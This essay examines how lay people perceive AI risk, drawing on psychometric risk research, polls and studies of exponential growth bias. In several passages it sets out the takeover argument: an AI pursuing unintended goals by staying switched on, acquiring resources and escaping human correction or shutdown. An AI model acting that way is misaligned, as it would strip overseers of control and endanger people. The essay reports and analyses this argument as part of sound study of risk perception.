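# Can the Public Grasp Abstract Technological Risk? Lay Understanding of AI Risk and How It Changes

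## What would it mean for the public to grasp an abstract risk?

Psychologists and survey researchers have studied since the 1970s how people without technical training judge the dangers of technology. They began with hazards such as nuclear power and pesticides, and many have turned to artificial intelligence (AI) since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Some of the harms they ask about already occur, including false information, biased decisions, fraud and lost work. The largest harm that has never happened is existential risk from AI, the possibility that AI causes human extinction or permanently removes humanity's control over its future. Scientists, campaigners and pollsters disagree about whether the public can grasp a danger of that kind, partly because they mean different things by "risk" and "grasp".

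### Risk, and what makes it abstract

A risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity, most simply by multiplying them. If a river has a 1 in 100 chance of flooding a town in any year, and a flood would do $50 million of damage, the risk to the town is $500,000 a year. An insurer can set a premium on that basis because people have recorded how often rivers flooded in the past.

There is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate the probability of one. A person who puts it at 10% is reporting a degree of belief, and some people think the number is therefore worthless. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) catalogued the arguments about AI that guests made on the Lex Fridman podcast, a long-form interview show. Two of those guests argued that a valid probability needs earlier occurrences and a known mechanism. That standard seems too strict, since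 under it no one could have validly put odds on the first moon landing. Still, when a member of the public gives a probability of AI extinction, no one can mark it right or wrong.

A risk is abstract when people cannot observe it directly. The agent may be invisible, as radiation is. The harm may arrive decades after the exposure, as with asbestos, or show up only in statistics. Air pollution shortens many lives, but a doctor can seldom identify a patient it killed. The event may also have never happened before, as with an AI takeover, where the agent would be software and so also invisible.

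How abstract a danger feels also depends on what people have lived through. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, a paper on how campaigners should talk about AI, call takeover scenarios "unprecedented and quite abstract". They say nuclear war was not abstract in the same way when the television film *The Day After* alarmed Americans in 1983, because viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima and millions of people remembered bombed cities. A 2026 blog post, *warning shots a theory*, draws the opposite lesson, arguing that governments understood the destructive potential of nuclear weapons before anyone had set one off. This is a fair point about governments, which had physicists to advise them, but it is little evidence about the public, which learned of the bomb from the news of Hiroshima.

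### Worry, likelihood, mechanism and priority

"Grasping" a risk can mean at least four things, and one person can do well on some and badly on others. Suppose a pollster phones Denise, a 54-year-old school bus driver.

| What the question measures | What the pollster asks | What Denise answers |
|---|---|---|
| Worry | How concerned are you that AI could threaten human survival? | Very concerned |
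| Likelihood | What is the chance, in percent, that this happens in the next 50 years? | 3% |
| Mechanism | How would it come about? | The army's robots start to hate us |
| Priority | What are the most important problems facing the country? | Rent, health care, crime |

An editor could use this one call to support a headline that people fear extinction, that they think it very unlikely, or that they hardly care. But Denise's answers are consistent. A 3% chance of eight billion deaths is 240 million expected deaths, so it is reasonable for her to be very concerned. She puts rent first because it is due on Friday and she has no idea what she could do about AI. Her weak answer is the one about mechanism, which few polls would ask about.

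Real surveys show some of the same gaps. According to Trippenbach and colleagues, around 60% of people in various polls say they are concerned about losing control of AI. But the public considers catastrophe unlikely and ranks AI as less important than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

Even careful writers switch from one sense to another. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, reports a September 2026 poll in which 73% of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. He then writes that 73% "believe there is a risk". That follows in a weak sense, since people rarely worry about things they think are impossible. But the pollsters did not ask how large respondents thought the risk was, so the 73% could include both people who put it at 1% and people who put it at 60%.

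Likelihood is slippery even when a survey asks about it directly. AI researchers use "p(doom)" as slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe, and Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) observes that inside a laboratory a p(doom) of 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. Almost nobody would board a plane on those odds. A layperson who hears the figure as a safety engineer's failure rate has understood the English and missed what the researcher meant. (Whether the researcher should be so relaxed about it is another matter.)

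A person's risk estimate also depends on the condition in the question. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed attendees of a Harvard talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They asked for the probability that *unimpeded* AI development would lead to extinction or severe disempowerment, and separately asked how confident people were in that estimate and how much priority the problem deserves. An attendee who answers 60%, but sees only a 10% chance that development will go unimpeded and no danger otherwise, should put the overall probability of an AI catastrophe at 6%.

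Comparing lay answers with expert opinion is a poor test of whether people understand the mechanism, because informed people dispute the mechanism itself. Koçak and colleagues traced disagreements between podcast guests back to their roots, the points on which the other differences depend. On existential risk, causal claims made up 40% of those roots, forecasts another 26%, and claims about present or past facts 19%. It would be unfair to fail Denise for rejecting an argument that some of those guests also reject. A fairer test is whether she could explain the argument's steps, whether or not she accepts them, without assuming that the robots hate anyone.

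### From immediate harms to extinction

"AI risk" covers dangers that vary greatly in how visible they are. The AI company Anthropic sorted them by time in testimony to the US Senate, partly reproduced in the forum post *partial transcript of recent senate hearing*. Bias, privacy and misinformation came first, then misuse of AI as it improves at science and engineering, then the question of whether truly autonomous models might threaten humanity. Sorting by concreteness gives a similar order, though job loss has to be added.

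Immediate harms are the most concrete, because someone has already received a fraudulent call or seen a fake video. But one person's story is much easier to grasp than a pattern. A biased hiring program may reject thousands of applicants, none of whom can tell from a single rejection that anything was wrong.

Job loss is only partly visible. People see layoffs, but they do not see the vacancies that employers never advertised, and the size of the eventual loss is a forecast. On the podcast, forecasts accounted for nearly half of the root disagreements about employment. In one passage, Trippenbach and colleagues group job disruption with extinction as something that may feel remote from daily life, but in their own test of campaign messages, jobs and children were the themes most likely to mobilise people. Perhaps both are right, because a person's own job is concrete even when a labour-market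 projection is abstract.

The risk of AI misuse is only partly familiar. Anyone can picture a terrorist, but hardly anyone has the knowledge to judge how much a chatbot would help one. In testimony that concentrated on biology, Anthropic said that some steps in making a bioweapon require knowledge that is not in textbooks or on Google, that AI tools could already supply part of it, and that there was a substantial risk they would supply all of it within two to three years.

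With loss of control the human villain drops out. An AI system pursues aims that its makers did not intend, and people cannot correct it or switch it off. Extinction lies one step further on. The argument for it that came up most often among pessimists in the catalogue of Koçak and colleagues, from 12 speakers, runs as follows:

1. AI systems become vastly more capable than people, with goals that do not match human welfare.
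2. Whatever the goal, the system does better at it by staying switched on and acquiring resources, so it seeks both.
3. Most possible goals leave no place for humans.
4. A capable enough system therefore displaces humanity.

The argument does not require the machine to feel anything, including hatred, and this is its biggest difference from the films. It also rests entirely on inference. Optimists on the same podcast dispute the second step, arguing that drives such as self-preservation came from evolution and that a designed machine need not have them.

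### Rival views of the public

Three views of lay people run through the debate: the complacency view, the fiction view and the plain-idea view.

According to the complacency view, people do not feel the danger viscerally, and they relax because no catastrophe has happened yet. Koçak and colleagues found this argument among six speakers. They had two language models separately extract each guest's conclusions and supporting premises from almost all of the podcast's first 493 episodes, then had a third model reconcile the results. Two doctoral students accepted 196 of 200 extracted arguments without reservation, so the catalogue is probably a good record of what guests argued. But its statement that people do not "viscerally grasp AI danger" is the models' summary of what six people said about the public without measuring it.

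In his TED talk *Can we build AI without losing control over it?*, the neuroscientist and author Sam Harris describes "a failure of intuition", a failure to detect a certain kind of danger. In Davey's (2016) account, *Sam Harris TED Talk*, most people "seem unable to marshal an appropriate emotional response".

Trippenbach and colleagues go further. They argue that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage poorly with what lies outside their own experience, and they conclude that much of the population "may be constitutionally incapable of engaging with" the message of existential risk. Their main evidence is the message test, in which 1,063 people responded to different themes and existential risk did worst in every demographic group. This is evidence of what makes people want to act, but it doesn't show that they are incapable of engaging with the message,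 because a person may understand an argument and still not join a campaign.

The fiction view starts from the opposite complaint, that people are afraid for bad reasons. Two of the podcast's speakers argued that a century of stories about robot takeovers has taught audiences to expect one, and that people also read human qualities into machines and overrate their intelligence. Chubb, Reed and Cowling (2022), in *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, heard similar complaints in interviews with 25 scholars in the summer of 2020. The scholars thought that the dominant stories present AI as either a menace or a miracle cure and mislead the public about what it can do. Chubb and colleagues acknowledge that they studied what specialists believe about the stories, so their study doesn't show how the stories affect audiences. Even if people did learn their fear from films, it may still be correct.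 Fiction more plausibly misleads people about how the harm would happen, as it has Denise.

On the plain-idea view, the idea of building something more capable than ourselves is alarming as soon as anyone states it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell opens Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* with the "nagging suspicion" that it might be a problem, and remarks that gorillas would probably regret it if they had accidentally created humans. He then explains that the danger is a machine that is very good at achieving something other than what people want, and dismisses Hollywood's spontaneously evil machines as silly. So in Russell's account, people easily feel alarm but need the reason for it explained.

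Katja Grace, a researcher who surveys AI experts, is more optimistic about explaining the risk to the public. In AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI*, she rejects the idea that only an intellectual elite can follow the case, and says she cannot remember having trouble discussing it with strangers. A make-up artist ranted to her at length about advanced AI, and a driver in Santiago agreed with her excitedly. She guesses that many people assume somebody programmed modern AI by hand, and that they might worry more if they learned that its makers adjust vast numbers of connections without understanding the result. Her conversations are only anecdotes, and drivers have a reason to agree with their passengers. Her guess about programming is more useful because researchers can test it with a survey.

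Nate Soares, who co-wrote the Harvard survey, puts some of the blame on the speaker. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, published by his employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), he calls the key concerns "straightforward and sensible" and says listeners take them seriously when the speaker shows no embarrassment. *warning shots a theory* likewise argues that people are inattentive or misinformed, which others can fix without waiting for a disaster. A commenter under that post objects that most beliefs are emotional and shift only after something visceral, but adds that the visceral thing need not be real. A vivid, well-founded scenario might be enough, in which case fiction could help.

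These views can be tested against one another. If the complacency view is right, worry should stay low until something terrible happens and then jump. If the fiction view is right, people should already be worried, describe film plots when asked how the harm would happen, and become calmer when they learn how real systems work. If the plain-idea view is right, people should become worried without any disaster, and an accurate explanation should, if anything, worry them more. A mixture is also possible, since someone can be frightened by the plain idea, imagine it unfolding as it does in a film, and still give it no priority.

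Most of the evidence on this comes from polls. A pollster puts the same questions to a sample of people, often one to three thousand, and weights the answers so that the sample matches the population on traits such as age and education. In a probability sample, the pollster recruits people at random, for instance by dialling random telephone numbers or writing to random addresses. The pollster can then calculate the likely sampling error, which for a simple random sample of *n* people is at most about 1/√*n*, or 3 percentage points for a thousand people. People who refuse to take part can still skew the result. In an opt-in panel, people sign themselves up to take surveys. Nobody knows how they differ from everyone else, weighting corrects only for traits the pollster has measured, and a bigger sample does not fix the problem. Roser cites an opt-in poll in which 20% of Americans under 30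 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, compared with 3% when the Pew Research Center put the same question to its randomly recruited panel. Rare and extreme opinions are the most exposed to this kind of error, because a few careless or joking respondents can outnumber the people who really hold them. Near-certainty that AI will kill everyone may well be such an opinion.

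## What makes a technology feel dangerous to lay people?

Polls measure how many people worry about AI, but they seldom show why one technology frightens people more than another. Psychologists have studied this question since the 1970s using the psychometric paradigm, in which people rate many hazards on many qualities and researchers look for patterns in the ratings.

Psychometric research on risk began as a reply to Chauncey Starr, an engineer who in 1969 used historical data to compare the risks and benefits of common activities. Starr concluded that the public tolerates risks about 1,000 times greater from voluntary activities such as skiing than from involuntary hazards such as food preservatives, when both bring the same benefit. *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, points out that this method assumes society has already found roughly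 the best balance between risk and benefit. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff led a team, including Slovic and Lichtenstein, that dropped this assumption and asked 76 people from the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, about risks and benefits directly.

### From nine ratings to two dimensions

Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the 1978 study with 83 Americans whom they recruited online in 2013. They kept the tasks and wording as close to the original as they could. The procedure runs as follows:

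1. Each participant studies a list of 30 activities and technologies, including swimming, vaccinations, handguns and nuclear power. Some participants judge only the risk of dying from each one, and others judge only its benefit to society.
2. They put the items in order, give the lowest a 10 and score the rest in proportion, so that an item twice as risky gets a 20.
3. They say whether the present risk of each item is acceptable and, if it is too high, how many times safer the item would have to become.
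4. They rate every item from 1 to 7 on nine qualities: whether people take on the risk voluntarily, whether death comes at once or later, how well the people exposed know the risk, how well science knows it, whether skill or care can avert harm, whether the risk is new, whether it kills people singly or in large numbers, whether people can think about it calmly or feel a gut-level dread, and how likely a mishap is to be fatal.
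5. The researchers average the ratings across participants, which leaves a grid of 30 items by nine qualities, and run a factor analysis on it.

Factor analysis exploits the fact that some qualities rise and fall together. People who call a hazard voluntary, for example, also tend to call it controllable and well known, so the nine columns hold much less than nine columns' worth of information. The analysis replaces them with a few underlying dimensions. With two dimensions, each rating (in standardised units) is approximately

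rating ≈ *a* × dread + *b* × unknown

Every hazard has its own dread score and unknown score, and every quality has its own *a* and *b*. A computer finds the numbers that best reproduce the grid, and the researchers choose the names "dread" and "unknown" for the two scores.

In the 1978 study, the first dimension, dread risk, combined catastrophic potential, certain death and gut-level fear. The other, unknown risk, covered hazards that were new, involuntary, delayed and poorly understood by science or by the people exposed. Nuclear reactors and DNA technology score high on both dimensions. Microwave ovens are unknown but not dreaded, nerve gas is dreaded but familiar, and bicycles are neither unknown nor dreaded. The characteristics that make up each dimension have since changed slightly. Later studies moved lack of control into dread, and by 2013 involuntariness also counted more toward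 dread. But Fox-Glassman and Weber found that people ranked the 30 risks in practically the same order, even though the online workers surveyed in 2013 had little in common with the League members surveyed in 1970s Oregon.

Dread has the most influence on how risky a hazard seems to lay people. According to Slovic and colleagues, the higher a hazard scores on dread, the riskier lay people think it is, the more they want the risk reduced, and the stricter the regulation they want. Experts' ratings instead follow the number of deaths a hazard causes in an ordinary year. Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987) gives the best-known example of this difference, comparing how four groups ranked 30 hazards. College students and members of the League of Women Voters both ranked nuclear power as the riskiest, while members of a business and professional club ranked it eighth and professional risk assessors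 ranked it twentieth. The club members differed from the other two lay groups as well as from the experts, so "the public" is only a loose description of the three.

People do not always demand action on the risks they rate highest. In 2013 handguns had the highest average risk score, 77, ahead of nuclear power at 64 and motor vehicles at 50. The participants who had judged risk wanted motor vehicles to be about eight times safer, but their average answer for handguns was close to no change. Perhaps the answers of people who wanted tighter gun laws were offset by those of people who wanted looser ones.

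The two dimensions also help predict which accidents alarm people. Slovic and colleagues asked 21 women to rate ten hypothetical accidents. The number of deaths determined how much grief they expected an accident to cause, but it was unrelated to how much hearing about the accident would worry them. Worry depended on whether the accident revealed something new about the danger. A bus skidding on ice reveals little, but a steering fault in a new car model suggests that other cars of that model may have it too. The researchers then asked 78 students how strongly a fatal accident with each of 30 technologies would serve as a warning of worse to come. The average answers had a correlation of 0.92 with a combination of the dread and unknown scores (1 is perfect). An accident that kills one or two people should therefore cause far more alarm if it involves a dreaded, poorly understood technology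 than if it involves a lawnmower.

### Feelings and memorable examples

Slovic proposed that people often judge how risky or beneficial something is by how good or bad it feels, a short cut known as the affect heuristic. *The Laws of Fear* (Sunstein, 2001), a legal scholar's long review of Slovic's work, describes an experiment that tested this. The experimenters gave people new information about either the risks or the benefits of an item, then asked them about the other. People who learned that the benefits were high judged the risks to be lower, and people who learned that the risks were low judged the benefits to be higher. This suggests that people don't judge risks and benefits separately. News that food preservatives are very useful, for example, could make them seem safer, even though it contains no information about their safety.

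People may infer that a technology with large benefits is safe because they assume it has been tested more carefully, in which case the inference is reasonable. But it is a bad inference for the AI extinction argument, which says that AI becomes dangerous because it is so capable. Someone who concludes that AI must be safe because it is useful is treating a premise of that argument as an objection to it.

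People using the availability heuristic judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. *Behavioral Decision Theory Perspectives on Protective Behavior* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1985) describes the standard demonstration, in which experimenters told people that motor vehicle accidents killed 50,000 Americans a year and asked them to estimate the toll from 40 other causes. People judged that accidents killed as many as diseases did, though diseases killed about 15 times as many. They also wrongly thought that homicide killed more people than diabetes. In general, they overestimated deaths from dramatic causes and underestimated deaths from undramatic causes that kill one person at a time.

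Availability explains only part of those results. People also overestimated rare causes of death in general and underestimated common ones. In *Risk Perceptions*, the policy scholar Ann Bostrom attributes that pattern to compression, a tendency to keep guesses within too narrow a range. Errors about particular causes are better evidence for availability, since homicide and diabetes differ far more in news coverage than in anything else that would affect people's guesses.

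There are no real cases of an AI takeover to recall, so availability could make the risk seem either too high or too low. Slovic and colleagues warn that a vivid film can bias people's sense of a risk, which would make a robot uprising seem too likely. But they also showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might fail to start. People judged versions with half of the causes removed to be about as complete as the full diagram, and professional mechanics did little better. This suggests that people can easily overlook dangers that nobody has pointed out.

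### Richer judgement or plain error?

In the late 1980s the US Environmental Protection Agency compared the public's worries with those of its own experts. The public's main health concerns included hazardous waste sites, radioactive waste and radiation from nuclear accidents, none of which the experts rated as a high concern. The experts gave a high rating to radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground, but the public put it near the bottom. The agency's spending seemed to follow the public's concerns. Whether it should have depends on why the two groups differed.

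Slovic argues that lay people and experts were measuring different things. Lay people can estimate annual deaths fairly well when asked. When asked about "risk", they also consider catastrophic potential, threats to future generations and dread, so their risk ratings differ even from their own estimates of deaths. In the 1985 paper, Slovic and colleagues call this lay model of risk "much richer than that held by most technical experts". On this view, an expert who tells the public that nuclear power kills fewer people than cars addresses only part of what they mean by risk.

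Sunstein accepts much of the data but rejects the conclusion. He argues in *The Laws of Fear* that "what matters, most of the time, is actual risk, not perceived risk", and that governments should usually follow the statistics. The researchers supplied the scales, so people did not bring up voluntariness or dread themselves. A person who wrongly believes that pesticides kill thousands will rate them badly on every scale, so the ratings may result from the fear. The qualities also don't easily explain some rankings. In one list of 90 hazards, people ranked smoking ninth and marijuana 85th, though both are voluntary and neither kills many people at once. Sunstein also objects that "dread" may be little more than another word for fear, in which case it cannot explain fear.

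Sunstein's explanation, which he takes from the political scientist Howard Margolis, is that lay people often see only the dangers of something or only its benefits, while experts see both. Parents in New York, for example, demanded that asbestos be removed from schools, but many decided it could stay once they learned that the schools would have to close for weeks.

People's risk ratings differ from their own estimates of deaths, which is Slovic's best evidence that fear doesn't come only from mistaken death counts. However, Bostrom cites a study by von Winterfeldt and colleagues which found that the probability of death was a main determinant of intuitive risk ratings, and that catastrophic potential also mattered. Both the probability of death and other features of a risk probably matter. Sunstein concedes that it is reasonable to give extra weight to dangers that are hard to avoid or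 that mainly threaten children, and calls experts who look only at the number of lives "genuinely obtuse".

Neither side gives enough weight to the fact that a technology's potential for catastrophe can add to its average death toll. Suppose a technology kills nobody in 999 years out of 1,000 and a million people in the remaining one. It kills 1,000 people a year on average, but in an ordinary year it kills none. A person who fears it may have calculated the risk correctly, or may have the wrong odds for the bad year. The debate about existential risk from AI is entirely about the bad year. No government has statistics on that, so Sunstein's advice works much less well for AI than for radon.

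It also requires experts who are less prone to bias than the public. Bostrom lists ways experts go wrong, such as relying on too little data and leaving human error out of their models, and notes that university scientists tend to see greater risks in nuclear power than scientists who work as business consultants. Similarly, Slovic found that toxicologists in industry were much more optimistic about chemicals than toxicologists elsewhere. A poll of AI experts could have the same problem, since many work for companies that sell AI.

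### How much the model explains

The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg, a persistent critic of the psychometric paradigm, argues that its success comes largely from averaging people's ratings. In *Perceived information technology risks and attitudes* (2002), he reports that the model explains about 20% of the variation in individuals' risk ratings, whereas studies of average ratings had suggested 60% or more.

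Averaging ratings across people can make dread seem to explain much more than it does for individuals. Suppose a hazard's dread score explains 20% of the variation in individual ratings, and the other 80% differs randomly from person to person. Averaging over 76 people divides the random part by 76, so it shrinks from 80 to about 1. Dread then explains 20 parts out of 21, or about 95%, of the variation in the averages, though individual ratings are no easier to predict. An earlier article, *A Discussion of the Limitations of the Psychometric and Cultural Theory Approaches*, therefore calls the model's explanatory power a "statistical illusion".

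In *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication*, Sjöberg adds that the many replications prove little because nearly all of them used the same misleading method. An experiment by Johnson and Tversky, which Slovic and colleagues describe, gives this some support. When people directly judged how alike 18 hazards were, without using any scales, their answers produced a different map, with homicide close to war and terrorism even though its profile on the risk qualities was very different. The researchers who built the paradigm themselves wrote that there is "no universal cognitive map". If people also judge new hazards by what they resemble, some of AI's reputation may come from film robots.

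Sjöberg also objects to the two dimensions themselves. Novelty explains little of perceived risk, and dread is probably a consequence of seeing a high risk. The dimensions also omit the sense that a technology tampers with nature, which accounts for some of dread's explanatory power in at least some data. Experts' judgements have much the same structure as the public's, except that experts see far less risk in the things they are responsible for. Nuclear engineers rated nuclear power as much safer than the public did but agreed with the public about radon.

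The paradigm's defenders have a good reply to the criticism about how much variance it explains. Most studies that stopped averaging ratings across people also changed the question. They asked why some people fear a given hazard more than others do, instead of why people fear some hazards more than others. In *Accounting for Variation in the Explanatory Power of the Psychometric Paradigm*, Bronfman, Cifuentes and colleagues (2007) used a survey in Santiago, Chile, to separate the two changes, and found that each reduced the explained variation by a similar amount. *Participant-focused analysis* (2008) likewise found that the usual factors explained individuals' judgements better than researchers had thought.

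Slovic and colleagues had run into the difficulty early on, when they reanalysed the answers of 95 lay people one hazard at a time. People who dreaded a hazard more tended to rate it as riskier, but the correlation reached 0.2 for only 13 of the 30 hazards. They called this "modest support" for applying the theory to individuals, which seems about right. The paradigm explains well why people in general fear nuclear power more than bicycles, but it explains little about why one person fears AI more than another does. The reply also doesn't settle the question of cause, because dread and perceived risk could be correlated whichever comes first.

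### Where AI falls

*Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026), a paper on attitudes to AI and road safety, draws on studies from 2024 and 2025 to describe AI as typically high in novelty and low in perceived controllability. Novelty is part of the unknown-risk factor and lack of control is part of the dread factor, so AI should sit in the same corner of the map as nuclear reactors. That position fits AI in general better than any single use of it. Asking a chatbot for a recipe is voluntary, and most people could stop. A loss of control over AI would be involuntary, possibly fatal to everyone, and poorly understood by scientists. If Sjöberg is right that novelty matters little, familiarity alone will not make AI much less frightening while people still feel that nobody controls it.

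Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, applied the rating method to AI on a large scale but left out the dread and unknown scales. They recruited 1,100 people in Germany from an online panel that matched the population on traits such as age and education. Each participant rated a random 15 of 71 short statements about what AI might do or be within ten years. Participants used six-point scales to judge whether each outcome would happen, how risky it was for them personally, how useful it was and whether it was good or bad overall. The researchers converted the answers to a range from −100 to +100.

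On average people thought the statements slightly more likely than not to come true (+13), fairly risky (+35), about neutral in usefulness (−5) and somewhat bad overall (−20). A selection shows the spread:

| In ten years, AI ... | Expected | Risk | Benefit | Overall value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is misused by criminals | +68 | +68 | −27 | −66 |
| supervises our private life | +56 | +67 | −28 | −51 |
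| administers justice in legal matters | −29 | +65 | −26 | −43 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | +18 | +57 | −24 | −46 |
| destroys many jobs | +46 | +49 | −14 | −34 |
| destroys humanity | −20 | +42 | −29 | −43 |
| independently drives automobiles | +69 | +36 | +22 | +4 |
| threatens my professional future | −18 | +15 | −20 | −28 |
| improves our health | +20 | +5 | +31 | +24 |

The overall averages depend on the choice of statements, many of which Brauner and colleagues acknowledge were plainly negative. Comparisons between statements are more informative. People expected AI to escape human control but did not expect it to destroy humanity, so many of them evidently do not think that one leads to the other. They also expected AI to destroy many jobs without threatening their own. Sjöberg found a similar gap in a 1999 Swedish survey, where people saw the risks of information technology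 as mainly a problem for others. Some of the German gap is reasonable, since more than a fifth of the participants had retired.

Participants gave the destruction of humanity an average overall value of −43, even though the two lowest possible answers were −100 and −60. They also rated it no more useless than AI that creates valuable art. It is hard to believe that anyone who pictured the event would answer this way. Some people may have rated it less negatively because they thought it would never happen, some may have refused to take it seriously, and some were probably clicking through. Brauner and colleagues say their method captures quick, heuristic reactions, and a quick reaction to six words about the end of the world is weak evidence of how bad people think it would be.

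People tended to give lower usefulness ratings to the statements they rated as riskier, with a correlation of −0.52 across the 71 statements. Risk and benefit together accounted for about 96% of the differences in overall value, and benefit had slightly more influence. Whether people expected something to happen had no clear relation to any of the other three ratings. The 96% figure is based on averages over some 230 people each, so Sjöberg's objection fully applies. It shows, unsurprisingly, that the statements people liked on average were the ones that seemed useful and safe on average.

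The link between risk and benefit is more interesting, because the 1978 study found little systematic relationship between the two. In that study some participants rated risks and others rated benefits, whereas in the German study each person rated both, one after the other. The affect heuristic predicts this difference in results, because a person's feelings can colour both ratings only when the same person gives them. But the German statements also differed from the 1978 hazards, and some of them, such as AI improving people's health, describe things that really would be both useful and fairly safe.

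When Brauner and colleagues asked what the rules for AI should focus on, 45% of participants chose human control and supervision. Transparency came second, with 13%. This fits the psychometric finding that hazards feel worse when nobody seems able to control them. Sunstein could object that the researchers had again supplied the options, though participants had several to choose from.

The German survey explained much less about who sees AI as risky. Older people saw more risk in AI, and people who felt knowledgeable about it saw less. Yet age, gender, comfort with technology and self-rated readiness for AI together explained only 6% of the differences in perceived risk between individuals. Some of the rest is random error, and some may reflect cultural worldviews, which the survey did not measure.

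## Which features of abstract risk does unaided judgement handle badly?

AI risk is hard to judge partly because of the nature of the danger. It may grow exponentially, has never happened, could kill more people than anyone can picture, and may seem far off. Psychologists have studied how people handle each of these features, mostly using examples involving pollution, epidemics, gambles and oil ponds.

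### Growth that keeps multiplying

Suppose a quantity doubles every six months. After five years, it has doubled ten times and is 1,024 times its starting value. Someone who sees it grow from 1 to 2 and assumes it will keep adding 1 every six months expects it to reach 11. The two forecasts are close early on (4 against 3 after one year), and three-quarters of the final amount is added in the fifth year, so a person who waits until the growth is obvious has little time left to act.

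People tend to underestimate quantities that keep multiplying, an error called exponential growth bias. *Exponential Growth Bias and the Law* (Teichman and Zamir, 2022) describes the founding experiment, which William Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria published in 1975. Participants saw a pollution index rise from 3 to 7, 20, 55 and 148 over five years and predicted its value five years later. The correct answer is above 20,000. In some versions, 90% of participants gave less than half the correct answer, and two-thirds gave less than a tenth.

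The experiment was flawed because its numbers do not follow an exact exponential curve, and because pollution need not grow exponentially, so a participant who expected it to level off may have been reasoning sensibly. But other researchers have since found the same bias with compound interest and with simulated duckweed spreading over a pond. People do extend straight lines well. In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) asked 521 people to continue trends on scatterplots, and the participants' answers for straight-line trends were precise and largely unbiased.

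Timmers and Wagenaar, in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, put the 1975 error into a formula. If a series really multiplies by *e*ᵇ each year, people answer as if it multiplied by

*α* × *e*^(*βb*)

Here *α* reflects a person's readiness to give large numbers, and *β* is the share of the growth rate the person takes into account. For most participants, *β* was about 0.2 when they saw a table of numbers and only 0.04 with a graph. In the pollution series *b* is 1, so the index grows by a factor of about 2.7 each year. A person with *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.2 uses a factor of 1.2 instead and predicts an index of about 400.

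Training reduces the error but doesn't remove it. Teichman and Zamir report that advanced students of economics and business, who had taken relevant courses, still underestimated growth, though less than other students did. Offering up to $75 for accuracy made no difference, and people with calculators did no better than people without them. When researchers asked participants how they had reached their answers, about a third said they had multiplied the growth rate by the number of periods, which gives the wrong answer with or without a calculator.

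The COVID-19 pandemic let psychologists study the bias while cases were growing. In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020) asked Americans in March 2020 to estimate the number of US cases on each of the previous five days. Participants underestimated the growth by 45.7% on average. They overestimated the counts for the first three days and underestimated them for the last two, so they had not simply failed to notice that the outbreak was serious.

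Lammers and colleagues then tried to correct the error. A three-sentence warning that cases were doubling every three days made people's estimates somewhat more accurate. In another experiment, everyone learned the doubling time, but some participants had to estimate cases on four intermediate dates before estimating them for day 15. Their final estimates were 173% higher than those of people who estimated only day 15. Both interventions also raised support for social distancing.

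The effect on estimates is better established than the effect on attitudes. Jäckle and Ettensperger (2021), in *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures*, repeated the step-by-step experiment with 128 German students. Those who received help gave estimates 142% higher, but they were clearly more supportive of only one of four measures, limits on social contact. Jäckle and Ettensperger also suspect that 10 to 15% of the American participants had answered carelessly. Random answers to a question like this are mostly far too high, which can make people seem to understand exponential growth better than they do.

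It is less clear whether instruction has a deeper effect. Teichman and Zamir say that feedback and guidance improved people's accuracy in the 1975 experiment, while Lammers and colleagues cite the same experiment as evidence that the bias resists instruction. Timmers and Wagenaar's formula suggests how both could be right. They note that experience with the task mainly raised *α*, meaning that people learned to give bigger numbers without becoming much more sensitive to how fast the series was growing.

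Changing the question works better than teaching. Schonger and Sele (2020), in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, gave 459 students at Swiss universities, none of them in science or engineering, an outbreak that starts with 974 cases and reaches a million in 30 days. Each student saw one of four wordings:

| How the growth was described | What the student had to estimate | Share who underestimated the growth |
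|---|---|---|
| 26% a day | Cases after 30 days | 90% |
| Doubles every 3 days | Cases after 30 days | 67% |
| 26% a day | Days until 1 million cases | 42% |
| Doubles every 3 days | Days until 1 million cases | 21% |

The median answer under the first wording was 15,000 cases. The median answer was exactly right under both wordings that asked for a number of days. Many individuals were still wrong, including those who overestimated the growth, whom the last column leaves out. Students who knew that other people underestimate exponential growth still underestimated it themselves.

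Inverting the series so that it shrinks also helps. Timmers and Wagenaar showed 35 students decreasing numbers, such as 22,026, 8,103, 2,981, 1,097 and 403, which shrink as land per person does when a population grows. Among those asked to predict a later value, the best quarter got it right. A shrinking series has already covered most of its range by the time people see it, and it cannot go below zero.

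All of these problems state or imply that the growth will continue. Real growth often slows, as an epidemic does when it runs out of people to infect. Someone who hears that a measure of AI progress is doubling every few months and expects it to level off may be predicting that chips or electricity will limit it, and calculating the result of continued doubling cannot show that this prediction is wrong.

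### Dangers with a clean record

A hazard with a 1% chance of striking each year has about an 82% chance of causing no incident in 20 years (0.99²⁰). A clean record is therefore likely whether or not the hazard is real. Someone who starts out thinking the hazard is as likely to be real as not should still put its probability at 45% after 20 years without an incident. The same record is stronger evidence against more probable hazards, since one with a 10% yearly chance of striking would have only a 12% chance of causing no incident in that time.

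The calculation favours AI because it assumes that the hazard stays the same from year to year. A clean record for weak systems is little evidence that stronger ones are safe. Anyone checking the record for human extinction will find it clean, because nobody would be left to check it otherwise.

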